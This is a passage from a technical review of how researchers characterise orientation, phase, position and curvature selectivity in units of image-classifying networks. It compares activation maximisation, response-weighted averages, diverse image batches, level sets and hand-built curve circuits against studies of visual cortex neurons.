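Mohan and colleagues tested units in vision transformers with 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths, and found half-widths mostly between 15 and 40 degrees. For each unit they used the stripe width that gave the highest index, which could have made some units look selective by chance. To control for this, they shuffled the orientation labels many times, chose the best width again after each shuffle, and counted a unit as selective only if its real index exceeded about 95% of the shuffled ones. This check would work equally well for convolutional units. But they subtracted the lowest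 response from each curve before computing the index, so responses of 101, 100, 100 and 100 would give L = 1. The index therefore needs to be read alongside the size of the response.

Henderson and Serences (2021) made the most detailed measurements of orientation selectivity in an ordinary image classifier, VGG16, in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*. They filtered photographs to keep only a narrow band of orientations, about 11.5 degrees wide, and randomised the phases. Each of their four image sets had 48 images at each of 180 orientations. They averaged each unit's responses at each orientation and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the averages. About 30% of the units did not fit the curve well, so a preferred angle and a width would not describe them adequately.

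Among the remaining units, preferred orientations in the middle and deep layers clustered around horizontal and vertical, and the most narrowly tuned units generally preferred those orientations. Horizontal and vertical edges are also the most common in photographs. To test whether the photographs caused the bias, Henderson and Serences trained new networks on upright images and on images rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees. The bias rotated with the training images, which is strong evidence that the networks learned it from the images and that the square pixel grid didn't cause it. The researchers caution that the bias's increase with depth may depend on the test images.

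*Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues, 2022) instead measured how much information a single VGG16 unit's response carries about the main orientation in a natural image patch. The study recorded 250 units per layer, then kept the 200 units and 500 images per unit with the clearest orientations. The information peaked in the fifth convolutional layer and then fell sharply, eventually below its level in an untrained network, which had no such peak.

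This decline is compatible with the narrow tuning that Henderson and Serences found in deep layers. Averaging over 48 images with the same orientation removes much of the variation due to other properties, so a deep unit's tuning curve can have a clear peak. The unit's response to an unfiltered photograph may depend mostly on those other properties and so reveal little about orientation.

Deep units can also have complicated tuning to the orientation of whole objects. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared units in AlexNet and VGG-16 with neurons in a higher visual area of the brain. As a wire-like object turned, most neurons' responses had a single, roughly bell-shaped peak, while the network units' responses typically had several peaks.

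*Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* tested network units with a line at 12 orientations in the centre of a pattern of concentric curves. The units' response to the line also depended on the background, especially in the middle and higher layers. A tuning curve measured on a plain background may therefore predict responses to photographs much better for early units than for deep ones.

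## Invariance to phase, position and deformation

An orientation tuning curve usually plots only the highest response across several phases at each orientation, so it doesn't show whether the response depends on the position of the stripes. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells responded to a slit at one angle almost anywhere in their receptive fields. Activation maximisation and averaging both misrepresent units like these, for different reasons.

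### The energy unit

For this calculation, let g and h be stripe patterns with the same orientation and width, with h shifted sideways by a quarter of a cycle. They are orthogonal over a whole number of cycles, and we scale each to length 1. The *energy unit*, a standard model of a complex cell, computes

r = (g·x)² + (h·x)².

Stripes at any other phase φ are a mixture of the two patterns. Among images of length ρ, the highest possible response is ρ², and every image of the form

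x = ρ(cos φ g + sin φ h)

reaches it, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. The best inputs therefore form a circle, with one image for each phase.

Activation maximisation returns a single point on this circle. The gradient is 2(g·x)g + 2(h·x)h, so each step multiplies the amounts of g and h in the image by the same factor and their ratio stays fixed. The starting noise therefore determines the phase of the final image. If the noise contains equal positive amounts of g and h, the search ends at 45 degrees. The result looks exactly like the optimised image for a unit with a single striped kernel at that phase. If the search starts from a blank image, the gradient is zero and the image never changes.

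The response-weighted average under white noise is zero, because every image cancels with its negative.

The second-moment matrix keeps the information that the average loses:

M = Σ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ / Σ rᵢ.

M equals the response-weighted covariance here because the average is zero. Let u = g·x and v = h·x, which are independent normal variables with variance 1. The value of M along g is the mean of (u² + v²)u² divided by the mean of u² + v². The mean of u² is 1 and the mean of u⁴ is 3, so this value is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the value along h is also 2. Along any pattern orthogonal to both, the value is 1, because the amount of that pattern is independent of the response. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2 span the plane that contains the circle of best inputs.

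Because these eigenvalues are equal, any two orthogonal patterns in the plane can serve as the eigenvectors. The analysis therefore returns two sets of stripes a quarter-cycle apart, but at an arbitrary phase. The phase does not matter, because replacing g and h with the recovered pair would leave the response to every image unchanged.

### A contrast-invariant unit in AlexNet

Fu's example of a unit that responds to opposite contrasts is unit 132 in AlexNet's second convolutional layer. Two of its inputs, first-layer channels 5 and 47, are oriented filters with opposite contrast preferences. When the image is a square on a plain background, one channel responds to the square's left edge and the other to its right edge. Reversing the contrast makes the two channels swap edges, so their combined output barely changes. According to Fu, the second-layer weights are not essential for this invariance.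 They are inhibitory on the left of the edge and excitatory on the right, which adds a preference for one side of the border.

Fu used only these two input channels to keep the mechanism simple, so the demonstration doesn't show how invariant the complete unit is. It does show, in a trained network, why weighted sums of first-layer kernels, such as virtual filters, can mislead. Lee and colleagues used such sums in 2008 to picture the second layer of a different kind of network.

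At a single place, the two channels together compute roughly |g·x|. Under white noise, this function has one eigenvalue of 2, for g, and the rest are 1, whereas the energy unit has two raised eigenvalues. The difference is informative because a unit that computes |g·x| is invariant to contrast reversal but not to phase in general. It responds to g and to −g, which is the same stripes shifted by half a cycle, but not to h, which is shifted by a quarter.

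### Shifts in position

A unit that tolerates shifts can have top patches that all contain the same pattern in slightly different places. Their mean is a smeared copy of the pattern. Suppose the pattern consists of stripes that repeat every P pixels, and the sideways shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Averaging then multiplies the contrast of the stripes by

exp(−2π²s²/P²).

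If s is 2 pixels, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 93% of their contrast, those that repeat every 8 pixels keep 29%, and those that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1%. A blurred mean patch may therefore come from a unit that requires fine detail but responds to it in several places.

Response-weighted averages of white noise have the same problem. If a unit adds the ReLU outputs of one kernel at several positions, its average is proportional to the sum of the shifted kernels. If the kernel is striped and the positions are evenly spaced over one cycle, the shifted kernels cancel and the average is blank. Covariance analysis can still find relevant patterns, but it treats the shifted copies as separate directions and returns mixtures of them.

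Researchers can avoid this by building the shifts into the model they fit. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (2016) describes a model that compares two patterns with the image at every position, combines the two results with a fitted nonlinear function, and takes the largest value over all positions. The model uses the same two patterns at every position, so it has few parameters, but it can represent as much as an ordinary model with about 50 to 100 separate patterns.

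Researchers fitted this model to neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, typically using about 30,000 film frames per neuron. Often, one of the two patterns was symmetric across the preferred contour and the other was antisymmetric. An antisymmetric pattern is roughly the difference between two slightly displaced copies of a symmetric one, just as an edge is the difference between two neighbouring bars, so adding a little of it to the symmetric pattern shifts that pattern sideways. These neurons therefore had both the local tolerance of an energy unit and the wider tolerance that comes from taking the maximum over positions. Neurons with the widest tolerance tended to prefer straighter contours.

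Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*, use a single parameter to cover both simple and complex cells. Leaving out the time dimension, their model is

r = N(Σ w_s G(c·x_s)),

where x_s is the image patch at position s, c is the shared filter, w_s is a bell-shaped map of how much each position counts, and N is a final nonlinearity. The function G leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a number α. If α = 1, G does nothing and the whole sum reduces to one linear filter, as in a simple cell. If α = 0, G is a ReLU, and the model adds up simple cells at different positions, as Hubel and Wiesel proposed for complex cells. If α = −1, G returns the absolute value.

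They fitted the model to cells in the visual cortex of cats, training it on 7,500 photographs. The values of α formed a continuum instead of two groups, and the phase sensitivity of the fitted models correlated strongly with the cells' measured sensitivity to the phase of gratings. Because gradient descent fits the model directly to the responses, this approach does not need white noise.

A model like this should suit a convolutional unit that pools copies of one pattern. It would less accurately describe a unit that responds only when different patterns appear in a fixed arrangement, such as a vertical edge to the left of a horizontal one, each with its own small range of positions.

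### Optimising several different images at once

Running activation maximisation from several starting images can reveal a perfect energy unit's invariance, because each run ends at a different phase. An approximately invariant unit is harder to recognise. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues simulated a complex cell whose response was at least 80% of its maximum at every phase. One phase still produced a slightly stronger response than the rest, and four out of six searches ended there, so most of the images suggested a unit that prefers a single phase.

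Their solution is to optimise a batch of images together, with a reward for differences between them. For a unit with response f, they maximise

L = Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards strong responses. In the second term, P(xᵢ) is the probability that a separate network, PixelCNN++, assigns to the image as a natural picture, and α (not the rectifier parameter above) is a small fixed weight. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so increasing it pushes them apart. All images have the same length, half the average for natural patches of that size.

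Using the average distance instead of the smallest would not guarantee that the images cover the circle. Suppose an energy unit has six images. If three have one phase and three have the opposite phase, the average difference between pairs is 108 degrees, the same as when the six phases are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart. The smallest difference is 0 in the first case and 60 degrees in the second, so only the smallest difference favours even coverage.

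Cadena and colleagues measure distance by the responses of the preceding convolutional layer instead of by pixels. This favours differences that affect the network's responses, but the batch may not show changes to which the preceding layer is already invariant.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between image diversity and response strength. They tried values from 0.02 to 20.48, doubling each time, and kept the largest one at which the average response stayed above a threshold. The threshold was 80% of the maximum for the simulated complex cell and 90% for units in trained networks. They chose the 90% figure partly by looking at the images. At a suitable λ, the images for the simulated complex cell had evenly spaced phases. For a simulated simple cell, the images could not become more diverse without greatly reducing the response.

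### Texture and shape units in VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues applied the method to early and middle layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG16. For each of the 256 channels in the layer conv3_1, they at least doubled the smallest distance within the batch while keeping the average response above 90% of the maximum. For some channels, the distance rose 100-fold. The same architecture with random weights allowed much less diversity, so the invariance comes from training. The largest increases are hard to interpret because they are relative to batches optimised without the diversity term. If those searches ended at almost the same image, the distance in the comparison batch was close to zero, and even a small absolute increase would give a large ratio.

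The batches revealed two kinds of invariance. One conv3_1 unit responds to a dark grid on a lighter background. Its response depends on the spacing of the lines, but hardly on their position, their angle or the background colour. Another unit responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. The shape's size and colour can vary, but its location can't. Cadena and colleagues call units of the first kind *texture detectors* and those of the second kind *shape detectors*.

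To measure phase invariance, they optimise an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that patches cut from anywhere in it produce a high average response. The *shift invariance index* is this average divided by the average response to the diverse batch. It is close to 1 if the unit responds to a texture wherever the patch falls. For one shape detector, the batch showed a circular pattern at the top right with rays towards the bottom left, but the large image showed only a field of oriented edges. Optimising a whole channel would hide the circle in much the same way.

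The other index measures tolerance to local deformation, such as moving one edge of a corner a little while the other stays in place. In a corner detector built from two energy units, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge, each edge can change phase separately. Mixing two effective images usually gives another effective image, because it only changes the phases again. Cadena and colleagues therefore average each of the 15 pairs in a batch of six images and rescale each average to the original norm. Their *linear combination index* is the mean response to these averages divided by the mean response to the batch. Texture detectors tend to score low, because averaging two shifted grids destroys the grid.

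A simulated complex cell would score high on both indices, but units in VGG-19 that scored high on one tended to score low on the other, especially in the conv3 layers. Shift invariance also decreased in the higher layers studied.

Cadena and colleagues found almost no phase-invariant units in ResNet-50, which was trained on the same photographs, in layers with receptive fields of similar size. They suggest this may explain why VGG networks work better for generating textures and transferring artistic styles. They also read the high linear combination indices in ResNet-50 as evidence of tolerance to local deformation. This evidence is weaker, because a unit with no invariance would have six identical images with identical averages, and so would also score 1. The ResNet-50 batches were less diverse than those for VGG-19, so some of the high scores may reflect a lack of invariance.

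### Level sets

The circle of best inputs is a special case of a level set. The *level set* of a unit at response c is the set of all images x for which f(x) = c. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, use level sets to define invariance, since any change that keeps an image within the same level set leaves the response the same. For images with n pixels, a level set is usually a surface with n − 1 dimensions.

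By this definition, even the simplest unit is highly invariant. The unit r = max(0, g·x) responds with 4 to every image with g·x = 4, whatever else the image contains. On an 8 × 8 square, these images form a 63-dimensional set, and so do the images that give an energy unit a response of 4. The two units differ clearly only near their maximum. Among images of a fixed length, the level set of the simple unit shrinks to a point as c approaches the maximum, while that of the energy unit shrinks to a circle. Most methods therefore look for invariance among images that produce nearly the highest response.

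Nobody can list a surface with thousands of dimensions, so Wang and Ponce sample from it. They generate images from codes z with a generator network G, and minimise

|f(G(z)) − c| + βD(G(z), I*).

The first term keeps the response close to c. In the second, I* is an optimised image for the unit and D measures how different two images look. The search moves away from I* when β is negative and towards it when β is positive. Some searches start at I* and others at a random code.

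Wang and Ponce ran 792,000 searches on 360 units in six layers of a ResNet50 trained to resist *adversarial examples*, images with small changes designed to make a network fail. At every layer, searches from random codes ended farther from I* than searches that started at I*. The distances were about 1.5 and 1.6 times as large in two middle layers, and the ratio was higher in later layers. Wang and Ponce conclude that most units have several separate peaks, and that ridges connect the peaks better in the middle layers. Their conclusion assumes that a search starting at I* can reach every part of its own region of the level set. If such searches often get stuck, the result would be the same even if all the images were connected.

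They also compared the farthest and nearest images that a search starting at I* could find with the same response. In the layer just before the output, the farthest images were on average only 1.77 times as far from I* as the nearest, while the ratios were much larger in the middle layers. The response therefore falls at a similar rate in most directions around a deep unit's peak. A middle-layer unit is more likely to tolerate one kind of change far better than others, as an energy unit tolerates changes in phase.

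Wang and Ponce describe a neuron in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, that responded most to a reddish-pink round object. They mapped its responses over a two-dimensional family of generated images. The images that produced 80% of the maximum response formed a loop, along which the object kept its shape while its colour passed through the whole hue circle. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, which supports the view that it tolerates changes in colour. The loop alone would be poor evidence, since any smooth peak on a two-dimensional map has closed contours around it. They found many other loops hard to describe in words.

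### Searching far from a reference image

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) present Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that searches for images as far as possible from a reference image at a chosen stage of the network while changing the unit's response as little as possible. It ranks candidates by whether any other candidate is at least as good on both goals and better on one, rather than adding the goals together with a fixed weight. A genetic-style algorithm then proposes new codes for a generator network, as in Xiao and Kreiman's gradient-free search.

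The method was tested mainly on 77 output units of ResNet50, with each unit's optimised image as the reference, but it also produced invariant images for units in intermediate convolutional layers. The kind of invariance it found depended on where distance from the reference was measured. Maximising distance in pixel values mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. A description of a unit's invariances is therefore incomplete unless it states how the search measured distance.

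In an adversarially trained ResNet50, the images that maximised pixel distance were farther from the reference than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies were, and they changed the response less than the most extreme of those copies did. But they still lowered the response by 34% on average, far more than the 10% that Cadena and colleagues allowed. Such images show which changes cause only a moderate loss of response, and a stricter threshold may exclude some of those changes.

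Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to sort images into 12 categories. People recognised the adversarially trained network's invariant images more often than the standard network's, but the advantage narrowed as the search maximised distance in deeper layers. They recognised the adversarially trained network's optimised images about as well as the original photographs. A researcher who looked only at those optimised images would therefore overestimate how closely the network's invariances match people's.

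The generator also affects which images a search can find. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), Wang and Ponce optimised images for the same monkey neurons with two generators, one that tends to produce textures and one that produces realistic objects. For one site in the inferior temporal cortex, the first search ended at a brown curved surface and the second at a bird-like animal on grass, yet the two sets of images produced similar firing rates. Both sets contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the second. Across recording sites, pairs of images from the same site were only slightly more alike than pairs from different sites, with average similarities of 0.414 and 0.397. Shared features may therefore explain only part of why such different images can drive the same neuron. In convolutional networks, the texture generator led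 to higher responses than the object generator in every layer tested, including the output layer.

### Continuous families and tests on living neurons

A batch of separate images leaves gaps between them, and blending two of the images may not fill the gap. Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, point out that averaging two sets of stripes at opposite phases gives a flat grey image, which does not drive a complex cell. They instead train a small network to draw a family of images. Its inputs are a pixel's coordinates and a number z, and its output is that pixel's brightness. Training rewards strong responses at every z, similar images for nearby values of z, and different images for distant ones. For a simulated complex cell, moving z around a circle moved the stripes through every phase. With two numbers instead of one, the network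 can also learn separate invariances to phase and orientation.

*Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) uses these families to compare neurons. The method learns a family for one neuron, then shifts, rotates, rescales and shears all its images together to drive a second neuron as strongly as possible. If the second neuron responds strongly to the whole family, it shares the first one's invariance. The result can depend on which neuron's family is used, because a simple cell's stripes drive a complex cell, but most phases in the complex cell's family do not drive the simple cell.

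Bashiri and colleagues applied this method to a network trained to predict the responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques. Among the 100 neurons that the network predicted best, they found two large groups, simple and complex cells, and three smaller ones with more complicated patterns. One of the smaller groups responded to checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes to them. Cadena and colleagues had earlier applied their diverse batches to a model of macaque neurons, found only simple and complex cells, and concluded that other major invariances were unlikely. The three smaller groups are evidence against that conclusion, but they don't disprove it. Bashiri and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by looking at the images, and they acknowledge that errors in separating the signals of neighbouring neurons could have created some groups. However,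 every group included neurons from both animals, and the image families also produced strong responses in a second model with a different architecture.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested optimised images on living neurons. They first trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses to photographs. They then optimised 20 images per neuron to differ as much as possible in their pixels while keeping the predicted response at or above 85% of the maximum. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the actual responses averaged 75% of the response to the single best image. In a smaller group of neurons, random alterations of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the optimised set, even though their pixel values were closer overall to those of the best image. The neurons therefore tolerate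 the particular changes found by the optimisation, rather than any small change to the best image.

Many of these neurons combined the two kinds of invariance that Cadena and colleagues had found in separate VGG-19 units. They needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field but responded to a texture at almost any shift in the other. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images from it. Images with a fixed part and a shifting texture produced 86% of the response to the original optimised set, compared with 31% for images in which the texture shifted across the whole receptive field.

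The shifting part usually preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues compare this to high-low-frequency detectors, units in artificial networks that respond to fine patterns on one side of the receptive field and coarse ones on the other. A single optimised image for such a unit would show both halves, but not that only one of them tolerates shifts.

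## Curvature selectivity

A short piece of a large circle is almost straight. If an arc of radius R crosses a receptive field L pixels wide, its middle lies about L²/(8R) pixels from the straight line between its ends. For a radius of 60 pixels, that is a quarter of a pixel in a field 11 pixels wide and a little over 3 pixels in a field 40 pixels wide. A unit with a small field therefore responds to the arc much as it would to a straight edge. Models of curvature detection usually address this by combining several oriented filters. In *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape*, each curvature filter consists of three oriented filters placed along a circle, in six sizes and with 13 different angles between neighbours. *Curvature Sensitive Cells in the Modular Structures of The Visual Cortex* (2026) likewise extends the usual orientation filters to two layers.

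Curves also have more properties to measure than edges do. An arc looks the same only after a full turn, whereas a set of stripes looks the same after a half-turn, so a tuning curve for an arc's direction has to cover 360 degrees. Radius also has to be varied, because a unit that responds strongly to an arc of radius 60 might respond only to that radius, to a broad range of radii, or even to straight edges.

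### Arcs of several radii

A unit might respond almost equally to thin arcs of any radius from 30 to 120 pixels, as long as they curve upwards from the centre of its receptive field. Its response might be very slightly stronger at a radius of 60 pixels.

In a mean patch, all these arcs coincide at the centre. At 20 pixels to either side, an arc of radius 30 has risen by 7.6 pixels and one of radius 120 by only 1.7. The mean arc is therefore sharp in the middle and about 6 pixels wide towards the ends. A line one pixel wide keeps roughly a sixth of its contrast there. A unit that responds only to arcs of radius 60, but tolerates rotations of 8 or 9 degrees either way, would give a similar picture, and so might a unit that responds most strongly to thick arcs.

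The result of activation maximisation depends on how the unit combines its responses to the different arcs. If it outputs the largest response, the search ends at one sharp arc, and the image does not show that other radii work nearly as well. If it adds up ReLU outputs for the different arcs, the gradient adds the patterns too, and the optimised image contains all the arcs at once. That image looks much like the mean patch, but it could also come from a unit that needs several nested curves. To find the range of radii, the researcher has to draw arcs of different radii and measure the unit's response to each.

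### The curve units of InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a family of curve-detecting units in InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The units are in an early layer, mixed3b, and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to curves in a different orientation.

The same researchers spent months studying ten of these channels more closely. They distinguished several claims that people treat as one when they say a unit "detects curves". One is causality, meaning that the response is caused by the curve itself, not by something that tends to accompany curves. Others are generality, meaning that the unit responds to many kinds of curve, and purity, meaning that it has no significant second function. They also claimed that the ten channels together cover all directions.

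The evidence that curves cause these units to respond comes mainly from activation maximisation. Every optimised image for these units showed a curve, even when the researchers rewarded differences between images. The curve is there because adding it raised the response, whereas a mean patch can show a pattern that merely accompanies the one the unit detects. The images also showed contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve, and small lines perpendicular to it, an effect the researchers call "combing". Averaging photographs would probably blur these lines. The researchers considered several explanations for combing, including the spokes of wheels and the markings on clocks, but none clearly fits best.

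Optimised images are much weaker evidence that the unit responds to only one kind of pattern. They make it unlikely that a quite different pattern excites the unit about equally strongly, but they would not show a second pattern that produced half the maximum response.

### Photographs sorted by response

To test purity, the researchers sampled photographs across the whole range of responses, including the negative values before the ReLU. They focused on channel 379, which responds positively in only 11% of cases. The strongest responses came from curves like the one in the optimised image. Weak positive responses came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees away from the preferred direction.

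Without seeing the responses, one of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images by hand as curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing direction or unrelated. The labels matched the responses well, and the images that produced strong responses were reliably curves.

But strong responses are rare, and most of the images labelled as curves, counted by how often they occur, produced a weak response or none. When each image is weighted by its response, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's total output. The researchers think the other 45% comes from labelling errors and from noisy images that wrongly activate the unit.

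They supported this explanation with attribution, which calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to a response. Before the ReLU, each contribution is the unit's output multiplied by its weight. Activation maximisation then turns the pattern of contributions into a picture. Many of the photographs that activate channel 379 most strongly show clocks, and the pictures indicate that the channel responds to the clocks' curves. The pictures also revealed faint curves in many images that the researcher had labelled as unrelated.

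This is good evidence about the clocks but weaker evidence about the faint curves. Many units in the previous layer respond to lines and curves, so a picture of their contributions will tend to include pieces of curves. The purity claim is therefore the least secure, and Olah and colleagues accept that there could still be a rare second kind of stimulus.

### Drawn curves

Photographs contain too few clear curves, and the radii of those curves are unknown, so they can't be used to test systematically how general the response to curves is. The researchers therefore drew curves, varying radius and orientation independently. Some of the simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The drawings that produced the strongest responses had a radius and orientation similar to those of the curve in the optimised image.

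Unlike the optimised images, the drawings also showed that the units tolerate a wide range of radii and even respond weakly to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. The units respond to tighter curves over a wider range of directions because a tighter arc of the same length turns through a larger angle. An arc 40 pixels long turns through 76 degrees if its radius is 30 pixels, but only 19 degrees if its radius is 120. A tight arc that points somewhat in the wrong direction is therefore more likely to contain a piece at the right angle.

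To check whether units with such broad tolerance respond to any shape with edges at suitable angles, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines. The units responded when either line matched part of the preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. Rounding the corner into an arc raised the response further, so the units do prefer curves, but the difference is one of degree. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, had little effect.

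The tolerance is not smooth, however. Barely visible changes in radius or orientation sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations. A tuning curve measured at only a few radii would miss these shifts. They also suggest that less regular changes to the pixels could alter the response even more.

To test the claim about directions, the researchers rotated photographs that strongly activated one of the channels. Its response fell along a roughly bell-shaped curve while the next channel's response rose. However, the channels left two large gaps in coverage, for curves near the top of the circle of directions. Other channels, which respond to curves in two very different directions, fill part of these gaps.

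Tests with drawn curves can mislead if nobody checks the results against photographs. In such tests, unit 406 in the next layer looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, with puzzling weaker responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, a more complicated preference that the drawings had tested only in part.

### Rebuilding the curve units by hand

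The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on choosing the right images. *Zoom In* shows the 5 × 5 grid of weights from an earlier, simpler curve unit to a mixed3b curve unit with a similar direction. The positive weights form a curve. At each point along it, a short piece of curve at about the right angle excites the later unit. Earlier units tuned to the opposite direction have negative weights along the same path. Some units two layers below mixed3b respond best to several nested curves, which the researchers think helps later units tolerate different radii.

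Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by building an artificial version of the circuit with weights set by hand. It follows the same sequence, in which simple oriented filters feed into line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed into full curve detectors. According to slides by Olah (2020), *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The network has about 50,000 parameters, but describing it takes far fewer numbers because most units are rotated copies of others.

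The hand-built units responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the tuning, because a mistaken account of what the intermediate units do would probably have led to different responses. The hand-built units could not handle varied colours and textures as the trained units do, so the mechanism does not explain that ability. The trained units also have many smaller weights whose purpose the researchers do not understand, and these could support a second function.

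### Angular position and curvature in AlexNet

Olah and colleagues also found curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, although they call this evidence anecdotal. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair had already searched AlexNet more systematically in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (2018), using a method designed for neurons in V4 of the macaque visual cortex. Many of these neurons respond to a particular kind of bump or dent at a particular place on an object's outline.

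The stimuli were 51 closed shapes, each shown at up to eight rotations, for a total of 362 images. The shapes were white on a black background, and the largest was a circle 32 pixels across. Pospisil and colleagues recorded 22,096 units, taking only the central position of each convolutional channel. They counted the same channel more than once, for example before and after its ReLU. More than four-fifths of the units were in the fully connected layers at the top of the network, where each unit receives input from the whole image, so results for the whole network mainly describe those layers. The analysis left out units with very sparse responses, including the 13% that responded to none of the shapes.

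The *angular position and curvature model* describes a shape by points along its outline. Point j of shape i has a curvature cᵢⱼ, from −1 for a sharp dent to +1 for a sharp bump, and an angular position aᵢⱼ around the shape's centre. The predicted response is

Rᵢ = k maxⱼ [exp(−(cᵢⱼ − μ_c)²/(2σ_c²)) × exp(−(aᵢⱼ − μ_a)²/(2σ_a²))].

Here μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a are the tolerances, and k sets the scale. The prediction depends only on the best-matching point on the outline, so the model cannot represent a unit that requires two features together or is suppressed by one. To fit a unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried all 65,536 combinations of 16 values for each of the four tuning parameters and chose the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses.

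One of the best fits was for unit 113 in the second convolutional layer (Conv2-113), where the model's predictions correlated with the unit's responses to the shapes at r = 0.78, accounting for about 61% of the variance. The unit's preferred feature was a sharp bump (μ_c = 1.0, σ_c = 0.39) at the upper left (μ_a = 135 degrees, σ_a = 23 degrees). The model predicts that rotating the shape by 45 degrees would lower the response to 15% of the maximum, if no other part of the outline matches better. Halving the bump's curvature to 0.5 without moving it would lower the response to 44%.

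For comparison with the brain, Pospisil and colleagues used earlier recordings from 109 V4 neurons, whose responses had a median correlation of 0.48 with the model. AlexNet's layers from the second upwards had somewhat higher medians, but noise in the neurons' responses lowers their correlations. After the researchers corrected for this noise, the median for V4 was higher than for any layer. AlexNet still had units across most of the range found in V4.

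The researchers ran two controls on these fits. When they shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of the correlations fell below 0.07, so the model cannot fit just any set of responses. In an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights, only 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the highest values found in the trained network. Good fits therefore depend largely on training, but moderate fits can arise without it, so they are weak evidence of learned curvature selectivity.

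### Moving the shapes

A V4 neuron tends to keep its preferences among shapes when the shapes move within its receptive field. To test this in AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues moved all the shapes sideways in steps of 2 pixels and compared the responses at different positions. If pᵢ is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i, their measure of translation invariance is

TI = Σ Cov(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σ SD(pᵢ)SD(pⱼ),

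with both sums taken over all pairs of positions. Cov is the covariance and SD the standard deviation. TI is 1 if the responses at every position are perfectly correlated, and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Positions where the responses vary little count for less than they would in a plain average of correlations.

Conv2-113 did poorly on this test despite its excellent fit. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the overall strength of its responses was still 87% of the maximum, but their correlation with the responses at the centre was close to zero. The unit was responding almost as strongly, but to different shapes. A map of response strength alone would have suggested that the unit had a high tolerance for changes in position.

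Invariance rose steadily with depth. Only the last four layers, from the fifth convolutional layer to the output, had median values close to or above that of 39 V4 neurons tested in a similar way. Invariance was much lower in the untrained network, so shared weights and max pooling are not sufficient to produce it, although people often attribute it to the architecture.

### What photographs added

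For each of seven layers, Pospisil and colleagues took the ten units that scored best on curvature and invariance together and examined their responses to 50,000 photographs. They looked at the patches that most excited or suppressed each unit and used the deconvolutional projection to locate the relevant detail.

Responses to photographs did not support describing units in the second convolutional layer as selective for curvature. Conv2-113 responded best to lines at one orientation and was suppressed by texture roughly perpendicular to them. The shapes it preferred had long edges at its preferred orientation that met in a point at the upper left, so a curvature model fit its responses closely even though the unit was selective for orientation. Other units in this layer responded to combinations of orientations, and they responded as well to the pattern on a bedspread as to the outline of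 an object.

The results were more favourable in the third to fifth convolutional layers. One unit responded to the lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolves' ears and steeples. Several responded to whole circles, and one of these preferred vehicle wheels. These examples are consistent with selectivity for curved boundaries, but the researchers judged them by eye. A unit driven by dogs' paws could also depend on their colour or texture, which the white shapes did not test. Because the shapes were white on black, the search probably also missed units that prefer dark objects.

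In the fully connected layers, shape seemed to account for only part of the units' responses. The photographs that produced the strongest responses included hourglasses, starfish and golf balls, and the projections spread over so much of the image that they revealed little. In the second to fourth layers, the best photograph produced a response about twice as strong as the best shape did. The response was four to five times as strong in the sixth and seventh layers, and more than eight times as strong in the last. Yet the responses to shapes still made sense. The output unit for red wolves, for example, preferred shapes with a dent at the top between two points, like a pair of ears.

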